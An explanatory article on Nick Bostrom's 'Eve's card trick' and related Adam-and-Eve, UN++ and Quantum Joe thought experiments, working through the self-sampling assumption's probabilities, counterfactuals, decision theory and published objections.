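# Eve's card trick and the self-sampling assumption

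## What is Eve's card trick, and why does it make her sure of the card?

Eve's card trick is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It belongs to the study of anthropic reasoning, which is about what people may conclude from being the particular observers they are, living when they do. Bostrom uses it to test one rule for drawing such conclusions, the self-sampling assumption. If Eve follows the rule, she becomes practically certain which card is on top of a deck she has never touched.

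Adam and Eve are the only people who have ever lived, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. One morning Adam shuffles a deck of cards. Later Eve, who has had no contact with the deck, decides that the top card will turn out to be the queen of spades (Bostrom writes "dame of spades"). To bring this about, she and Adam firmly resolve to have a child unless the queen is on top. According to Bostrom, they can then be "virtually certain" of finding the queen when they look, although nobody has rigged the deck and the ordinary chance is 1 in 52.

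Bostrom presented an early version of this material at a London conference in November 1998. The card trick appears in his doctoral dissertation, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), where Eve makes her decision at noon. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), an article in the journal *Synthese*, Bostrom moved the decision to later the same morning. The new time better fits his joke, already in the dissertation, that Adam and Eve seem to manage psychokinesis and backward causation before breakfast. He told the story again in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, chapter 9 of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

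### The rule Eve follows

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising credences given new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The new odds of one hypothesis against another are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads. A two-headed coin was certain to land heads and a fair one had a chance of one half, so the odds are now 2 to 1 that the coin is two-headed.

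Eve's evidence is unusual because it concerns who she is. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is a rule for assigning probabilities to such evidence. Under SSA, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from a set of observers, called your reference class. The rule only sets probabilities and doesn't assume that a draw actually took place. In the card trick, Bostrom uses the universal reference class, which contains all past, present and future intelligent observers. Your birth rank is your place in the order in which these observers come to exist. If there are N observers in total, SSA gives you a 1/N chance of having any particular birth rank.

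*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, chapter 4 of Bostrom's book, gives reasons to adopt this rule, starting with a case called Dungeon. A hundred prisoners sit in separate cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, and each has to guess the colour of their own. Under SSA, each prisoner should have a credence of 90% in blue, which is also what most people say. If everyone bets on blue, ninety of them win. And if the prisoners all share one credence, any value other than 90% exposes them to a set of bets on which they are bound to lose money as a group.

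Dungeon is easier than Eve's situation, though. The number of prisoners is fixed, and none of them knows which cell is theirs, whereas Eve knows who she is but is unsure of the number of other people. Bostrom covers this sort of case with another story, Incubator. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates ninety-nine more people, in cells 2 to 100. You wake in one of the cells, knowing all this but not your cell number, and your credence in heads is one half. Then you step outside and see the number 1 on your door. You were certain to be in cell 1 if the coin landed tails, and had a 1% chance of being there if it landed heads, so the odds for tails are now 100 to 1.

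On this view, you still count as a random sample after you learn your number, just as a ball drawn at random from an urn is still a random draw after you read the number on it. A low number is still evidence that the urn holds few balls. Eve is in much the same position as the person who has read the 1, with a deck of cards in place of the coin. Unlike that person, Eve always knew where she came in the order, but Bostrom doesn't require the earlier ignorance to be real, because he uses it as a way to clarify one's conditional probabilities. In *The Doomsday Argument*, chapter 6 of the book, he finds significant differences between Incubator and the case of people reasoning about the size of their own species, and he calls the argument from one to the other inconclusive until someone bridges those differences.

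### The calculation

Bostrom gives no numbers for the card, so the figures below apply the method he uses for one of the companion stories to a 52-card deck.

Leaving aside who she is, Eve gives the queen a credence of 1/52 and the other cards together 51/52. Her evidence is that she is among the first two people. If the queen is on top, the couple stay childless and only two people ever live, so the probability of that evidence is 1. If some other card is on top, there will be N people in all, and SSA gives her a chance of 2/N of being among the first two. The odds for the queen are therefore

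(1/52 × 1) : (51/52 × 2/N) = N : 102.

(There is a small wrinkle in Bostrom's own notation. In the dissertation the evidence is a birth rank of two or less, as here. In the book it is a rank of exactly two, to which he gives a probability of 1 if only two people ever live, where SSA strictly gives one half. Done consistently, the two versions lead to the same odds.)

If having a child would lead to a total of 102 people, Eve's credence that the queen is on top is 50%. At 10,098 people, it reaches 99%. At 2 billion, the odds in favor of the queen are about 20 million to 1. They are this high because if another card is on top, Eve is one of the first two people among 2 billion, which under SSA has a one-in-a-billion chance. The queen being on top requires only a 1-in-52 coincidence, so Eve finds it far more likely.

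Eve could name several cards in a row, with Adam reshuffling each time and the couple resolved to have a child unless she gets every card right. The odds that she names all k cards correctly are N to 2(52^k − 1). Each extra card multiplies the number of people needed for the same odds by about 52.

| Cards named | Total population for an even bet | Odds of all correct, if N is 2 billion | Credence |
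|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 20 million to 1 | over 99.9999% |
| 2 | 5,406 | 370,000 to 1 | over 99.999% |
| 3 | 281,214 | 7,100 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 14.6 million | 137 to 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 760 million | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 6 | 39.5 billion | 1 to 20 | 5% |

With 2 billion people depending on the outcome, the trick works for four cards, is unreliable for five and is almost useless for six. A thought experiment can extend it to less likely outcomes by using a larger population. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) describes a machine that, unless the next hundred hands in a certain poker game all contain royal flushes, guarantees a future population larger than Graham's number, which is too big to write out with ordinary exponents. By Eve's reasoning, people living before the game should expect a hundred royal flushes.

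### What the story takes for granted

The calculation rests on several conditions, and some are much more demanding than others.

The trick works only if there are no other observers. Bostrom stipulates that Adam, Eve and any descendants are the world's only inhabitants, and adds that if God set up the situation, God must not count as an observer. If 2 billion people lived on a distant planet whatever the card was, being one of the first couple on Earth would be very unlikely in either case. It would be only about half as likely if Earth filled up as well, so Eve's credence in the queen would be roughly 4%. Pereira, in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020), makes a similar point about other worlds: if Adam and Eve think that worlds generally produce billions of people, and those people belong in their reference class, it makes no difference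 whether their own world does.

The couple must also be certain to carry out their intention, and certain that a child would lead to a huge population. This is the most fragile part of the story. Say there is a 1% chance that they would stay childless even with the wrong card on top, because they lose their nerve or turn out to be infertile. That failure would explain Eve's early birth rank just as well as the queen would, so her credence in the queen drops from odds of 20 million to 1 to about 66%. With a 10% chance of failure it drops to 16%, and it stays above 99% only if the chance of failure is below about 1 in 5,000. More potential descendants do not help, since the doubt is about whether there will be any. Bostrom asks how Adam could know enough about his world, or rule out that he is dreaming. He suspects, however, that realistic numbers would shrink the effect without removing it,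 and 66% is indeed still far above the original 1 in 52.

The argument requires Eve's descendants to be in her reference class. If they were mindless automata, they would not count as observers. Eve would then be one of two observers whichever card was on top, and her credence in the queen would stay at 1/52. Bostrom also assumes that no other rule, such as the self-indication assumption (SIA), offsets SSA. Under SIA, your existence alone favours hypotheses with more observers.

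The couple intend to have a child *unless* the queen is on top, which strictly speaking leaves open what they do if she is. The calculation above assumed that they would then stay childless, but a weaker assumption is enough. If there is an even chance that they would have a child anyway, the odds for the queen halve, to about 10 million to 1. Even if the chance is 99.9%, the odds are still about 20,000 to 1. But if they would certainly have a child in either case, the effect disappears. Eve is then one of the first two among N people whatever the card is, so the factor 2/N appears on both sides and cancels, and the odds go back to 1 to 51. The trick therefore depends on a link between the card and the size of the population. Bostrom removes this ambiguity in a later story, Quantum Joe, in which a lone scientist connects a cloning machine to a random number generator. If the number is a zero,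 the machine is destroyed, and Joe has no materials left for reproducing in any other way.

### Foreknowledge, a wounded deer and the past

The card trick is the third of three stories about Adam and Eve, all with the same mathematics. In the first, Serpent's Advice, the couple know that if they have sex Eve may become pregnant, and that they would then be expelled from Eden and have billions of descendants who fill the Earth with misery. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if Eve conceives they will have been among the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable, whereas their position is exactly what one would expect if she does not. Bostrom puts the ordinary chance of pregnancy at about one half and calculates that SSA lowers it to below one in a billion. It seems that Eve can foresee that she will not conceive, despite anything she may know about human reproduction.

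In Lazy Adam, Adam is tired of hunting, and the couple have a foolproof way of producing a child. They form the firm intention to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam can then rest and wait for the deer. Bostrom suggests that the ordinary chance of a wounded deer passing on a given morning is one in ten thousand, so if having a child would lead to 2 billion people, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that the deer comes. Adam seems to be moving an animal by will. He can repeat this on other mornings, but the number of potential offspring required grows much faster than with cards. Bostrom estimates that two mornings would take at least on the order of ten million offspring, and ten mornings about 10^40. The figure for two mornings looks too low. By the formula used for the cards, an even chance of two deer takes about 200 million people.

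Unlike Eve's pregnancy and the deer's arrival, which are not yet settled when the couple act, the shuffle in the card trick is already over when Eve chooses her card. Her resolve could affect the deck only by working backwards in time. The calculation shows only whether she should expect to see the queen, not whether she has such a power.

The finished shuffle also matters for an objection from the philosopher John Leslie. According to Bostrom, Leslie thinks Eve should not regard the risk of pregnancy as negligible, because the world is indeterministic and SSA reasoning works smoothly only where the relevant part of the future is as good as determined. Bostrom does not accept this restriction. Even if he did, it is hard to see how it would undermine Eve's conclusion about the card, since the top card is already fixed and, if Eve is certain to carry out her resolve, the rest is fixed too.

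Pereira replaces the card with a digit of pi, which mathematics already fixes. Adam and Eve know pi to two decimal places, have found a way to calculate it to five, and resolve to have a child unless the fifth decimal is a 7. If they start by giving each digit one chance in ten, and having a child would lead to 2 billion people, the same arithmetic gives odds of about 111 million to 1 in favor of a 7, although the digit is actually 9.

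Bostrom is interested in the couple because the Doomsday argument applies the same inference to humanity's future. In his example, someone whose birth rank is about 60 billion starts with a credence of 5% that there will be 200 billion humans in total and 95% that there will be 200 trillion. That birth rank is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so their credence in the smaller total rises from 5% to about 98%.

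## Would Eve really have power over the deck?

Bostrom thinks Eve's resolve would not put the queen on top, and that if a first couple had really tried the trick, it would almost certainly have failed. He gives a detailed argument only for Lazy Adam, the story of the wounded deer. In the *Synthese* article, he writes that he thinks a similar analysis works for the other two stories, but he does not carry it out. The steps about the card below therefore adapt what he says about the deer, and in places the card is the easier case.

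One correct card would hardly persuade anyone that Eve had special powers, but four in a row might, since the chance of that is about 1 in 7.3 million. Bostrom thinks it debatable whether even a long run of successes would amount to causation, since that depends on the circumstances and on one's theory of causation. He grants for the sake of argument that it would, but argues that SSA gives us no reason to think such a run would have occurred.

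### What Eve expects and what happens

The calculation shows what Eve has reason to expect, but it doesn't determine which card is on top. The story is consistent with her finding either the queen or the four of hearts. If she finds the four, her expectation was wrong even though her reasoning was sound.

Bostrom illustrates this with an outside observer, an intelligent being who does not belong to the reference class, though he wonders whether such a being is possible. The observer knows everything Eve knows about the world, including her resolve, but cannot think "I am Eve" or "I am one of the first two people". In the deer story, this observer assigns the ordinary chance of 1 in 10,000. With the card, the observer would give the queen a probability of 1/52, because the observer has no birth rank and so no surprisingly early one to explain.

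Eve cannot bring the observer to share her confidence by talking. If she says "I am Eve", the observer learns only that the speaker is Eve. She moves from 1/52 to near certainty because of indexical information, which is information about who, where or when you are, as opposed to what the world contains. To the observer, the 52 possible top cards are equally likely, and 51 of them would make Eve mistaken.

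### What would have happened

Suppose that Adam and Eve existed, never tried the trick, and had billions of descendants, including us. It is common sense that the trick would have failed if they had tried it. Bostrom thinks that if accepting SSA meant giving up this belief, that would count strongly against SSA, so he wants to say more than that Eve might be wrong.

Bostrom judges this counterfactual, or claim about what would have happened, using a simplified version of a theory from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is more like the actual world than any world with A but not C. Bostrom's version compares worlds only on their laws of nature and their history up to the time of the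 intention.

In the deer case, the closest world is one in which no deer comes. The deer in such a world could be exactly where they actually were when Adam formed his intention, but a deer that arrives when Adam intends it to would probably have to start from somewhere else. A lasting match between Adam's intentions and the deer's arrivals would also suggest that the laws of nature in that world allow psychokinesis, and as far as we know the actual laws do not.

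Adam shuffled before Eve decided, so the order of the deck is part of the history that the test holds fixed. Whichever card was on top would still have been there had Eve made her resolve, so she would have found the queen only if it was already on top. We don't know which card was on top, so we should give a credence of 1/52 to the claim that Eve would have succeeded.

Lewis's fuller theory gives the same result. It allows a small departure from actual history just before the supposed event, so that the event can happen. In his example, a few extra neurons fire in Richard Nixon's brain and Nixon presses the nuclear button. A similar change in Eve's brain, well after the shuffle, would be enough for her to form the resolve. Changing the card as well would take an earlier departure, which the supposition doesn't require.

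We can also speak more loosely and say that the past would have been different. Lewis imagines that Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and that Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. If Jim asked for help today, there would have to have been no quarrel. Lewis calls this back-tracking and sets it aside as non-standard, but it would not help Eve anyway. Back-tracking works for Jim because the quarrel stops him from asking, whereas the top card does not influence what Eve does, since she has had no contact with the deck. In Pereira's version, where having the child depends on a digit of pi, the couple even more plainly lack power over the outcome, because the digit is the same in every possible world.

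### Why Eve cannot borrow our answer

Eve can follow this reasoning, but she can't use it to reach our conclusion because she doesn't know one of its premises, that many people lived after her.

Bostrom sets out the difficulty in three statements. For the card, let E be "Eve makes the resolve" and C be "the queen is on top". Before she decides, Eve seems to know that each of the following is very probably true:

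(1) If E, then C.

(2) If not E, then not C.

(3) If not E, then C would have been false even if E had been true.

By (1), Eve will succeed if she tries. By (3), if she doesn't try, she would have failed had she tried. Bostrom's solution is that the two statements rest on different people's probabilities. Statement (1) is based on Eve's, P_Eve(C | E) ≈ 1, while the support for (3) comes from ours, P_we(not C | E) ≈ 1. Unlike Eve, we know that people's intentions have not gone on to match events in this way, and that we are not among the first two people.

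Whether Eve made the resolve also changes the probability of failure more for the card than for the deer. If she did, we can be certain that the queen was not on top, since otherwise we would not be here. If she did not, our existence is no evidence about the deck, and the probability that she would have failed is 51/52, or about 98%.

Eve can predict that later people would be sure she failed, but she need not adopt their opinion, because she doesn't know that they will exist. Normally, you should adopt someone's opinion if you know that they have all your information and more, and reason as well as you do. But to Eve, later people are hypothetical, and their probabilities are one set among infinitely many that she could consider. If she did know that later people would exist, she would have to give the queen a probability of zero, which is lower than the outside observer's 1/52.

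Once Eve has made her resolution, "there will be later people" and "the top card is not the queen" are either both true or both false. If having a child would lead to 2 billion people, she gives each statement a probability of about 1 in 20 million. She cannot assume that there will be later people in order to work out whether the top card is the queen.

### A sign of the card, not a cause of it

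Eve's resolve can be evidence about the card without influencing it. Her choice may seem to affect the card if learning only that she has made the resolve is enough to make her almost certain of the queen. Bostrom compares the resolve to a falling barometer, which is a good sign of rain but does not cause it.

The comparison with a barometer is imperfect. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and rain, so the reading becomes worthless if someone pushes the needle down by hand. Eve's resolve and the card have no common cause, and she can make the resolve at will, yet under SSA it is still evidence of which card is on top. Her birth rank links the two, since being so early would be an extraordinary coincidence if the wrong card were on top.

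*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), by the physicist Ken Olum, describes an experiment that shows how a person's position could carry such information. Ten people go into the first ten of a thousand numbered rooms, and the tenth person flips a coin and calls it. If the call is right, the experiment ends, and if it is wrong, the experimenter fills the other 990 rooms. Suppose the experimenter can foresee the result. If the call will be right, she puts you in one of the first ten rooms, and if it will be wrong, she puts you in any of the thousand at random. When you find yourself in the first ten, the odds are 100 to 1 that the call will be right. The tenth person still has no influence on the coin, and you can infer the likely result from your room because the experimenter used her foresight to place you there.

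If the experimenter instead fills every room by drawing people at random from a large pool, you learn nothing about the coin from being in one of the first ten. No experimenter with foresight placed Eve in the world, but under SSA she reasons as if one had. Olum concludes that this reasoning is incorrect.

In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, the astronomer Ćirković is less troubled by the possibility that SSA implies backward causation. He sees no reason to rule it out in advance unless it leads to a "bilking" paradox, in which a later event causes an earlier one that then prevents the later event. A familiar example is a time traveller who kills his own ancestor. Ćirković finds no such paradox in cases like UN++, because conclusions drawn from the number of future people don't remove anything those people need in order to exist.

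But Adam could easily obstruct Eve's resolve by looking at the top card and talking her out of the plan whenever he sees the queen. She would then make the resolve only when some other card was on top, and if she knew what Adam was doing, making it would tell her that the queen was not there. The resolve is only a sign that the queen is on top, and Adam's interference stops it from being one. If the resolve actually put the queen there, his interference would produce a contradiction.

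### UN++: taking Eve's place ourselves

We can see Eve's mistake because we know something she doesn't. In Bostrom's next story, UN++, we don't have that advantage. In 2100, an all-powerful and extremely stable world government called UN++ learns of n possible gamma ray bursts nearby, each with a 90% chance of happening soon. The bursts would damage human settlements without destroying them all. UN++ resolves to respond to each burst by building enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever have lived by m. By Eve's reasoning, UN++ can be confident that there will be no bursts, provided m is large enough compared with n.

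Bostrom doesn't say how large m must be. If the bursts are independent, SSA gives a probability of (m/(m + 9))^n that none of them happens. For a single burst, this probability is one half when m = 9. For ten bursts, 99% confidence that none will happen requires m to be about 9,000, and if all ten happened anyway, UN++ would have to multiply the human total by more than 10^39. Bostrom doubts that a plan with a long list would be feasible for similar reasons, but he sets the doubt aside.

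Creating UN++ would be very hard, but it would not take magic. This suggests an objection to SSA. We have the power to create UN++ and have it adopt the plan. If we did, SSA would lead us to expect the bursts not to happen, and if they failed to happen for long enough, that would mean we had prevented them. So we already have a paranormal power over gamma ray bursts, which is absurd.

Bostrom rejects the last step. Let A be creating UN++ and having it carry out the plan, and let C be the run of missing bursts. We may have strong reasons to believe both of these:

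(5) If we do A, we will have brought about C.

(6) We can do A.

It does not follow that we have strong reasons to believe this:

(7) We have the power to bring about C.

The reason is that (5) and (6) are compatible with a further statement:

(8) If we don't do A, it is false that C would have occurred had we done A.

We have power over the bursts only if, when we hold back, it is still true that we could have stopped them. Statement (5) covers only the case in which we go ahead, and (8) implies that if we hold back, we could not have stopped them. The probability behind (5) is high because it takes our birth rank into account. Bostrom suggests leaving out such indexical facts when judging what would have happened, especially if counterfactuals are used to define causation, because causation should not depend on who is asking.

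Olum finds it strange to hold (5) and (8) together. In his example, a nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, and humanity plans a huge programme of space colonization if it does. The same reasoning applies if the star has already exploded or failed to explode but the light has yet to arrive, which makes the case similar to the card trick. (5) and (8) don't contradict each other, since they concern different cases. But (8) offers only limited reassurance. Bostrom concedes that if we knew for certain that UN++ existed and would carry out its plan, and that the story's other conditions held, then under SSA we should expect the bursts to fizzle out. On the assumption he granted his critics, we would also have reason to believe in paranormal causation.

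He replies that SSA makes it astronomically unlikely that we will be in that position. If UN++ carries out the plan, either a series of unlikely coincidences follows or we are among the very first of an enormous number of people, and under SSA both are extremely improbable. Suppose we start with a 50% credence that UN++ will carry out a plan for ten bursts, with m at 9,000, and that the human total stays the same if it doesn't. Taking our birth rank into account lowers that credence to about 1 in 10 billion, which is also roughly the ordinary chance that none of the ten bursts happens. This defence has an awkward side, because it is itself the kind of prediction that made the card trick look strange, namely that people who seem quite able to adopt a plan almost certainly won't.

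### Is it rational to use such a plan?

Bostrom considers whether Eve would have power over the deck separately from whether SSA is true, since defenders of SSA will call its advice rational and critics will disagree. The answer depends on a wider dispute in decision theory. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich asks whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether it is enough that an action is highly correlated with something desirable. Causal decision theory takes the first view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it requires outcomes to depend on acts causally, not merely evidentially.

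Suppose Eve wins a prize if the queen is on top, wants to avoid having a child, and will stay childless if she makes no resolve. Under a non-causal theory, she compares her prospects given each choice. If having a child would lead to 2 billion people, making the resolve raises her credence in the prize from 1/52 to almost 1, with about one chance in 20 million of a child. She should therefore make it unless having a child would be more than about 19 million times as bad as the prize is good. A causal theorist would disagree because the card is already in place. If it is the queen, the resolve gains Eve nothing, and if it isn't, the resolve leads her to have a child, so she should not make it.

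Decision theories divide in the same way over UN++'s plan. Non-causal theories recommend it if the bursts would be bad enough. Causal decision theory rejects it if missing bursts would be mere coincidence. If a long run of missing bursts would instead count as causation, UN++ has power over the bursts if it adopts the plan and lacks it otherwise, but it must choose before it knows which is the case. If it expects to adopt the plan, it has reason to think it has the power, and therefore reason to adopt the plan. If it expects not to, it has reason to think the plan would be useless. Bostrom calls this a "somewhat degenerate decision problem", in which UN++ should choose whatever it initially guesses it will choose.

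The guess can come from SSA. On the figures above, UN++ should be almost certain that it won't adopt the plan, so it has reason not to. Eve's guess can go the other way. Suppose she would certainly have a child without the resolve, starts out equally likely to make it or not, and plans to name four cards in a row. Only the resolve followed by four correct cards would keep the population at two. If 2 billion people would otherwise come, under SSA she should be about 99% sure in advance that she will make the resolve. If four correct cards would count as causation, causal decision theory then gives her reason to make it.

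## Is Eve's confidence a good reason to reject the self-sampling assumption?

Even if Eve has no power over the deck, under SSA she should still be nearly certain of a card she has not seen, and ordinary evidence about shuffling would not change that. In Bostrom's Serpent's Advice, Eve studies a huge pool of pregnancy statistics from human drones, whose lobotomies keep them out of her reference class. Under SSA, she should still consider the risk of pregnancy effectively nil. Similarly, Eve could watch automata shuffle the deck a million times and see the queen come out on top once in every 52 shuffles. Her starting credence of 1/52 already reflects that frequency, and her birth rank outweighs it.

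In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom calls the consequences that survive his analysis "sufficiently repugnant to motivate going beyond SSA", where "SSA" means SSA with the universal reference class. He admits he has no further argument to compel someone willing to live with them. At the end of the chapter, he describes three pieces of advice as deeply counterintuitive: that Eve need not worry about pregnancy, that Adam should expect a deer, and that Quantum Joe should second-guess quantum physics. The card trick is not on this list, although it rests on the same arithmetic.

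Bostrom's own arguments for SSA and against SIA seem to lead to these conclusions, so he generalizes SSA rather than dropping it. His general theory includes SSA with the universal reference class as a special case. Someone untroubled by Eve's confidence can therefore accept the general theory and go on reasoning as before.

### Is Eve just unlucky?

Bostrom rejects the argument that SSA is unreliable because it would mislead Eve. Probabilistic reasoning always misleads some people in unusual circumstances, and being one of the first two humans is highly unusual. A fair assessment has to include normal cases such as Dungeon, where ninety of the hundred prisoners win by following SSA and only about fifty would win by guessing at random.

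Bostrom concedes that Eve's case is more complicated than Dungeon, and he does not work out what would happen overall if everyone in the Adam and Eve stories followed SSA.

The following test, which is not Bostrom's, does this for the card trick. Suppose there are 52 equally likely worlds, one for each possible top card. In each, the first couple makes the same resolution as Eve, and having a child would lead to a total of 2 billion people. Every couple is nearly certain that the queen is on top, and 51 of the 52 couples are wrong. By this count, Eve is not an exceptional user of the assumption, because almost everyone in her position makes the same mistake.

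A supporter of SSA would count differently, by picking a world at random and then picking a person at random from everyone who ever lives in it. Suppose we do this 52 billion times, so that each world comes up about a billion times. In the queen's world, all billion draws land on a member of the first couple, because there is nobody else. In each of the other 51 worlds, only about one draw in a billion does. We therefore draw someone from a first couple about a billion times in the queen's world and about 51 times in the other worlds combined, so nearly every time we land on a first couple, they are right.

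We can also score the two policies by asking everyone who ever lives whether the queen is on top. Later people always answer correctly, since they would not exist if it were. Only the first couple's answer can make the two policies' scores differ.

| What first couples say | Average number of people wrong per world | Average share of people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The queen is on top | 1.96 | about 1 in a billion |
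| The queen is not on top | 0.04 | 1 in 52 |

Couples who follow SSA make far more mistakes, but in crowded worlds, where two people are a tiny share of the population. Eve should keep the ordinary odds if the aim is to minimize the number of people who are wrong, and follow SSA if the aim is to minimize the average share of people who are wrong. We can't use Dungeon to choose between these aims. It always has a hundred prisoners, so the policy that leaves the fewest of them wrong also leaves the smallest share wrong.

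Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton propose settling disputes of this kind by comparing the expected squared error of each method. In his annotated *Preprint archive*, Bostrom doubts this will work, because errors matter more in more probable worlds and the rival methods disagree about how probable the worlds are.

The 52-world test has the same limitation. It treats the worlds as equally likely, as an outside observer would, but under SSA Eve no longer does so once she takes her birth rank into account. She thinks her own world is almost certainly the queen's, and that the 51 mistaken couples are people who might have existed but didn't. So we can't use the number of mistaken couples to refute her without assuming the odds she disputes. But Bostrom's defence doesn't show that she is right either, because SSA's success in Dungeon is weak evidence that it works when the population size is uncertain.

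### An unreasonable expectation

Matthew Adelstein, in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, thinks that Bostrom has answered the wrong complaint. The complaint is that Eve should not be nearly certain of the queen, even if the queen turns out to be there. Likewise, if a theory of probability told anyone who felt lucky to be 90% confident that a coin would land heads, that would be a decisive objection to the theory, because 90% would be the wrong credence even for people whose coins did land heads. Adelstein also writes that the first two people could not safely prevent a pregnancy by making sure that it would lead to many descendants.

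The comparison with luck is not quite fair to SSA. Feeling lucky has no bearing on a coin, while SSA at least provides a reason why Eve's birth rank bears on the card. Adelstein needs to explain why this reason is a bad one, and he appeals to the principle that the probability of a future event should not depend on its consequences. We can be confident that Alexander the Great existed because his existence predicts evidence we already have, which Adelstein says a future event cannot do.

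Olum had earlier appealed to a similar intuition, that the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth should not depend on whether the impact would wipe out humanity. Ćirković accused him of confusing objective and subjective probability. The asteroid's objective chance of hitting the Earth does not depend on what would happen to us, but Ćirković thinks the probability at issue is subjective and reflects our ignorance. Adelstein replies that the intuition does not come from this confusion. He is talking about what an observer should believe, and he finds it just as odd for someone's credence in an event to depend on what would happen afterwards.

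The card trick doesn't quite fit Adelstein's principle as he words it, because the shuffle is a past event, like Alexander's life. But unlike Alexander, the top card has left no trace that Eve could have seen. Her place at the start of history was settled before Adam touched the deck, and the card affects only what happens next. To apply here, the principle has to cover past events whose relevant consequences are all in the future. A supporter of SSA will reject this version too, because under SSA Eve's early position, which she already knows, is evidence about how many people will come after her.

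Save the puppy is a thought experiment that supports the same objection without a first couple or a pregnancy. You wake up as the only person in existence. A boulder is rolling towards a puppy that you cannot reach, but you have a button that creates a trillion more people. You firmly commit to pressing it unless the boulder swerves. If the ordinary chance of a swerve is one in a million, SSA implies that the puppy is about a million times more likely to live than to die.

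In another version, the boulder has already crushed the puppy or missed it, and you don't know which. You commit to pressing the button if you learn that the puppy is dead. As in the card trick, the outcome is settled but hidden, and your commitment ties the number of future people to it. Under SSA, you should expect to find the puppy alive. That would make sense if a reliable predictor had foreseen your commitment and put a force field around the puppy. But nobody has protected the puppy here, and your only reason for optimism is that a trillion people would follow you if it were dead.

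### Leslie: only where the outcome is settled

John Leslie restricts SSA reasoning to outcomes that are as good as determined, so under his restriction it would not apply to some of these cases, such as the pregnancy and the deer. Bostrom reports no comment from Leslie on the card, which is already in place when Eve makes her resolution.

Suppose Eve makes the same resolve about two cards, one on top of the deck that Adam shuffled this morning and one that a quantum device will choose this afternoon. If Leslie is right, Eve can stay close to 1/52 for the afternoon card, because nothing has yet determined it, but she should still be almost certain of the morning card. Leslie's restriction would then remove the appearance that Adam can summon deer by willing it, but Eve would still appear able to choose a card retroactively, which is at least as strange.

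Leslie might reply that the deck is settled but the later population is not, since births depend on chance events. But the couple are certain that a child would lead to a very large population, and the calculation requires only that. The restriction helps even less with the digit of pi, which was always determined. Pereira thinks using the digit makes things worse for SSA.

Bostrom rejects the restriction. He adds that even if it were right, we could still judge SSA by what it would imply if we knew the world was deterministic. That makes the pregnancy and deer cases relevant again too.

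### Quantum Joe and objective chance

Leslie's restriction concerns outcomes that nothing has yet settled, and there is such an outcome in Bostrom's story about Quantum Joe, the lone scientist with a cloning machine. Joe's random number generator is a quantum device with a one-in-ten chance of producing each digit from 0 to 9. The machine will make ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. Under SSA, the odds of a zero are 10,001 to 9, so Joe should be about 99.9% confident of an outcome he knows has a 10% chance.

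Bostrom stipulates that quantum physics gives the right chances and that Joe knows this. He also rules out the many-worlds interpretation, on which every digit would come up in some branch of reality.

Joe's confidence seems to violate the Principal Principle, which David Lewis proposed as the link between chance and belief. Roughly, if you know that the objective chance of something is 10%, your credence in it should be 10%, unless you have "inadmissible" information. Someone who has glimpsed a coin after it landed has inadmissible information, and no longer has to give heads a credence of one half. Bostrom uses a later version of the principle, because an early formalization turned out to be inconsistent:

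P(B | HT) = Ch(B | T)

Here B is the outcome, H is the complete history of the world up to some time, T is the complete theory of chance, P is a rational person's credence and Ch is the objective chance at that time. Joe knows the theory and everything relevant in the history, so the formula seems to give him a credence of 1/10.

Bostrom replies that the principle does not apply to Joe, because Joe's knowledge of his own place in the human species is inadmissible. On Lewis's view, chances summarize patterns of local facts. Chances are meant to be objective, so these facts do not include indexical ones. Joe can consistently hold that the chance of a zero is 10% and that he should still expect a zero.

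This reply shows that SSA and the Principal Principle can both be true, but it gives no independent reason to think that Joe's position tells him anything about the digit. Seeing how a coin landed is inadmissible evidence because the landing caused what you saw. But Joe was alone before the device ran, and his being alone is evidence about the digit only if SSA, or something like it, is correct. A critic of SSA can therefore accept everything Bostrom says about chance and still hold that Joe should keep his credence at 10%. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) develops a version of the Principal Principle that defuses the Doomsday argument, which uses the same style of reasoning.

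The card trick poses the problem less directly. Once Adam has shuffled, the queen is either on top or not, so the objective chance of its being there is 1 or 0. The figure of 1/52 describes Eve's ignorance, so SSA does not require her to depart from a chance she knows. There may still be an indirect conflict, because if the shuffle was truly random, the chance was 1/52 just before it began, and Eve has not seen any of the cards since. But a card shuffled by hand might never have had such a chance, whereas Joe's digit certainly has one.

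### Could anyone be in Eve's position?

Ćirković has also doubted that anyone could be in the situations these stories describe. Bostrom credits him with suggesting that "coherence gaps", such as the difficulty of Eve ever being sure enough that the story's conditions hold, might make the consequences less troubling.

Bostrom suspects that realistic numbers would only shrink the effect. He also answers that the people involved could have spent a long time checking the conditions and have several independent lines of evidence that the conditions held.

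Eve could also try for a more likely outcome by resolving to have a child unless the top card is red, which has an ordinary chance of one half. If there is a 10% chance that the couple would stay childless even after a black card, her credence in red is still about 91%, and if that chance is 50%, her credence is about 67%. Both figures are clearly above one half, even though the same doubts would ruin the trick with the queen.

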